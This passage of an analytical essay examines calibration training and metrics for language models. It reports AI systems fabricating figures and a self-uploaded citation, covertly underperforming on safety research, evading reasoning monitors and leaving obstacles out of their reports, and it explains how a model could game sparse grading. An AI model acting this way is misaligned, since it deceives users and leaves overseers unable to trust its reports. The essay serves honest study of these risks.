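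By 2026, there was plenty of evidence that language models make some errors and omissions for reasons other than ignorance. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes tests, run with the evaluation company Apollo Research, for "covert actions", which it defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. The tests found problematic behaviour in o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research tasks without telling the user, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a blog post that quotes the report at length.

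In one incident described in Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, a model could not find earnings figures for a county in California, so it made some up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. The model lacked the information, as in the classifier argument, but it had just searched for the figures and failed to find them, so the missing warning was not a failure to notice a gap in its knowledge.

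In the other incident, an agent had to name lakes above a certain size and give a web citation. It found the right lakes but could not supply the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. High confidence in the answer would have been justified, and the response would have counted as a success on a calibration test, even though the citation was deceptive.

### What calibration training can do about a strategic report

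A report is strategic if a system chooses it for its effect on the reader. Calibration training can reduce overconfidence even in a system that reports strategically, at least where someone grades the answers. The training update depends on the stated confidence and the outcome, so it penalizes systematic overstatement whatever the cause.

However, a proper scoring rule makes accurate reports the best strategy only for a system with nothing else to gain from the report. Under the reward that Damani's group used, the expected loss from misstating confidence is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the actual chance of being right. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right and the model states 95%, the expected loss is 0.72, where a right answer earns 1. A model that gained more than 0.72 from having its answer accepted would do better by overstating its confidence.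 If graders check only one answer in a hundred, the expected loss falls to about 0.007.

A calibration score also cannot show why an answer was wrong. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers with 99% confidence and get 990 right. The first model's ten errors are ordinary mistakes, while the second knew the right answers and gave wrong ones on purpose. Both models are perfectly calibrated and have identical ECE, Brier score and AUROC, because these metrics use only confidence and outcomes. Training that improves those scores therefore does not favor the first model over the second.

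A model may also behave differently in situations its training didn't cover. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Calibration training might go wrong in a similar way. It uses questions with known answers, so it rewards "state accurate confidence" and "state accurate confidence when someone can check" equally. A model that had learned the second rule would pass any test with an answer key but could still mislead people on questions whose answers they can't check.

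A check that does not depend on the model's own report, such as a probe of its internal state, could help. Lu found that simple probes mostly reflect whether a model accepts an answer, so they tend to miss sincere mistakes. They might be better at catching deliberate errors, since the model would presumably reject the answer internally while stating it with confidence. Lu did not test this, and a gap between internal state and stated confidence would not prove deception, because Miao and Ungar found large gaps in models with no apparent motive to deceive. Calibration training might make such gaps more informative by removing those that do not come from deception, but this has not been shown.

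Another candidate is reading the model's written reasoning, which also has limits in current models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. The card also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Calibration training therefore seems most useful against the errors it was designed for, which are still common. It protects much less against a system that has reasons to mislead, and a good calibration score could be harmful if people took it as evidence of honesty.

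### What developers report

If developers regarded calibration as a safety property, their reports would probably include it. In the September 2026 review mentioned in the first section, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public technical reports and model cards for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine included results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none on calibration. The 2023 GPT-4 report had included a calibration result, but later releases did not follow its example. The reviewers call their check illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

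They attribute the omission to convention rather than difficulty. They also think it makes models worse, because developers train for what they measure. The omission affects research too. Researchers often use a model to grade other models or write training data, but they rarely check whether its confidence tracks its accuracy.

Newer model documentation discusses related properties, some of them labelled calibration. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the card counts calibration as part of honesty. The tests described in the summary check for false statements of fact, hallucinations about the input, acceptance of false premises and giving in to pressure. A model might do well on all of these tests and still state inaccurate probabilities.

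thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* includes a passage from the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that calls the model "poorly calibrated" about novelty. The phrase summarizes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model for biology research, and the model overrated small variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered. This is a useful warning, but it is a verbal judgment that doesn't compare stated probabilities with results.

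According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This concerns misreporting, which may matter more for safety than an ordinary calibration error. None of these findings is a calibration score, though the cards may contain one elsewhere.

Scores for hallucination and abstention are the easiest to mistake for calibration. *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th on its non-hallucination rate. An example with 100 questions shows how far the hallucination rate can differ from calibration:

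| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong | 4 | 24 |
| Declined | 20 | 0 |
| Stated confidence in each answer | 100% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate | 17% | 100% |
| ECE | 0.05 | 0 |

Model F has a far lower hallucination rate than Model G, and most people would probably prefer to use it. Model G is better calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify its 24 errors. Ranking the models by only one of these measures would mislead a buyer who cared about the other.

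Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result come with a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. The choice of score would matter, because Brier scores would mostly repeat the accuracy column.
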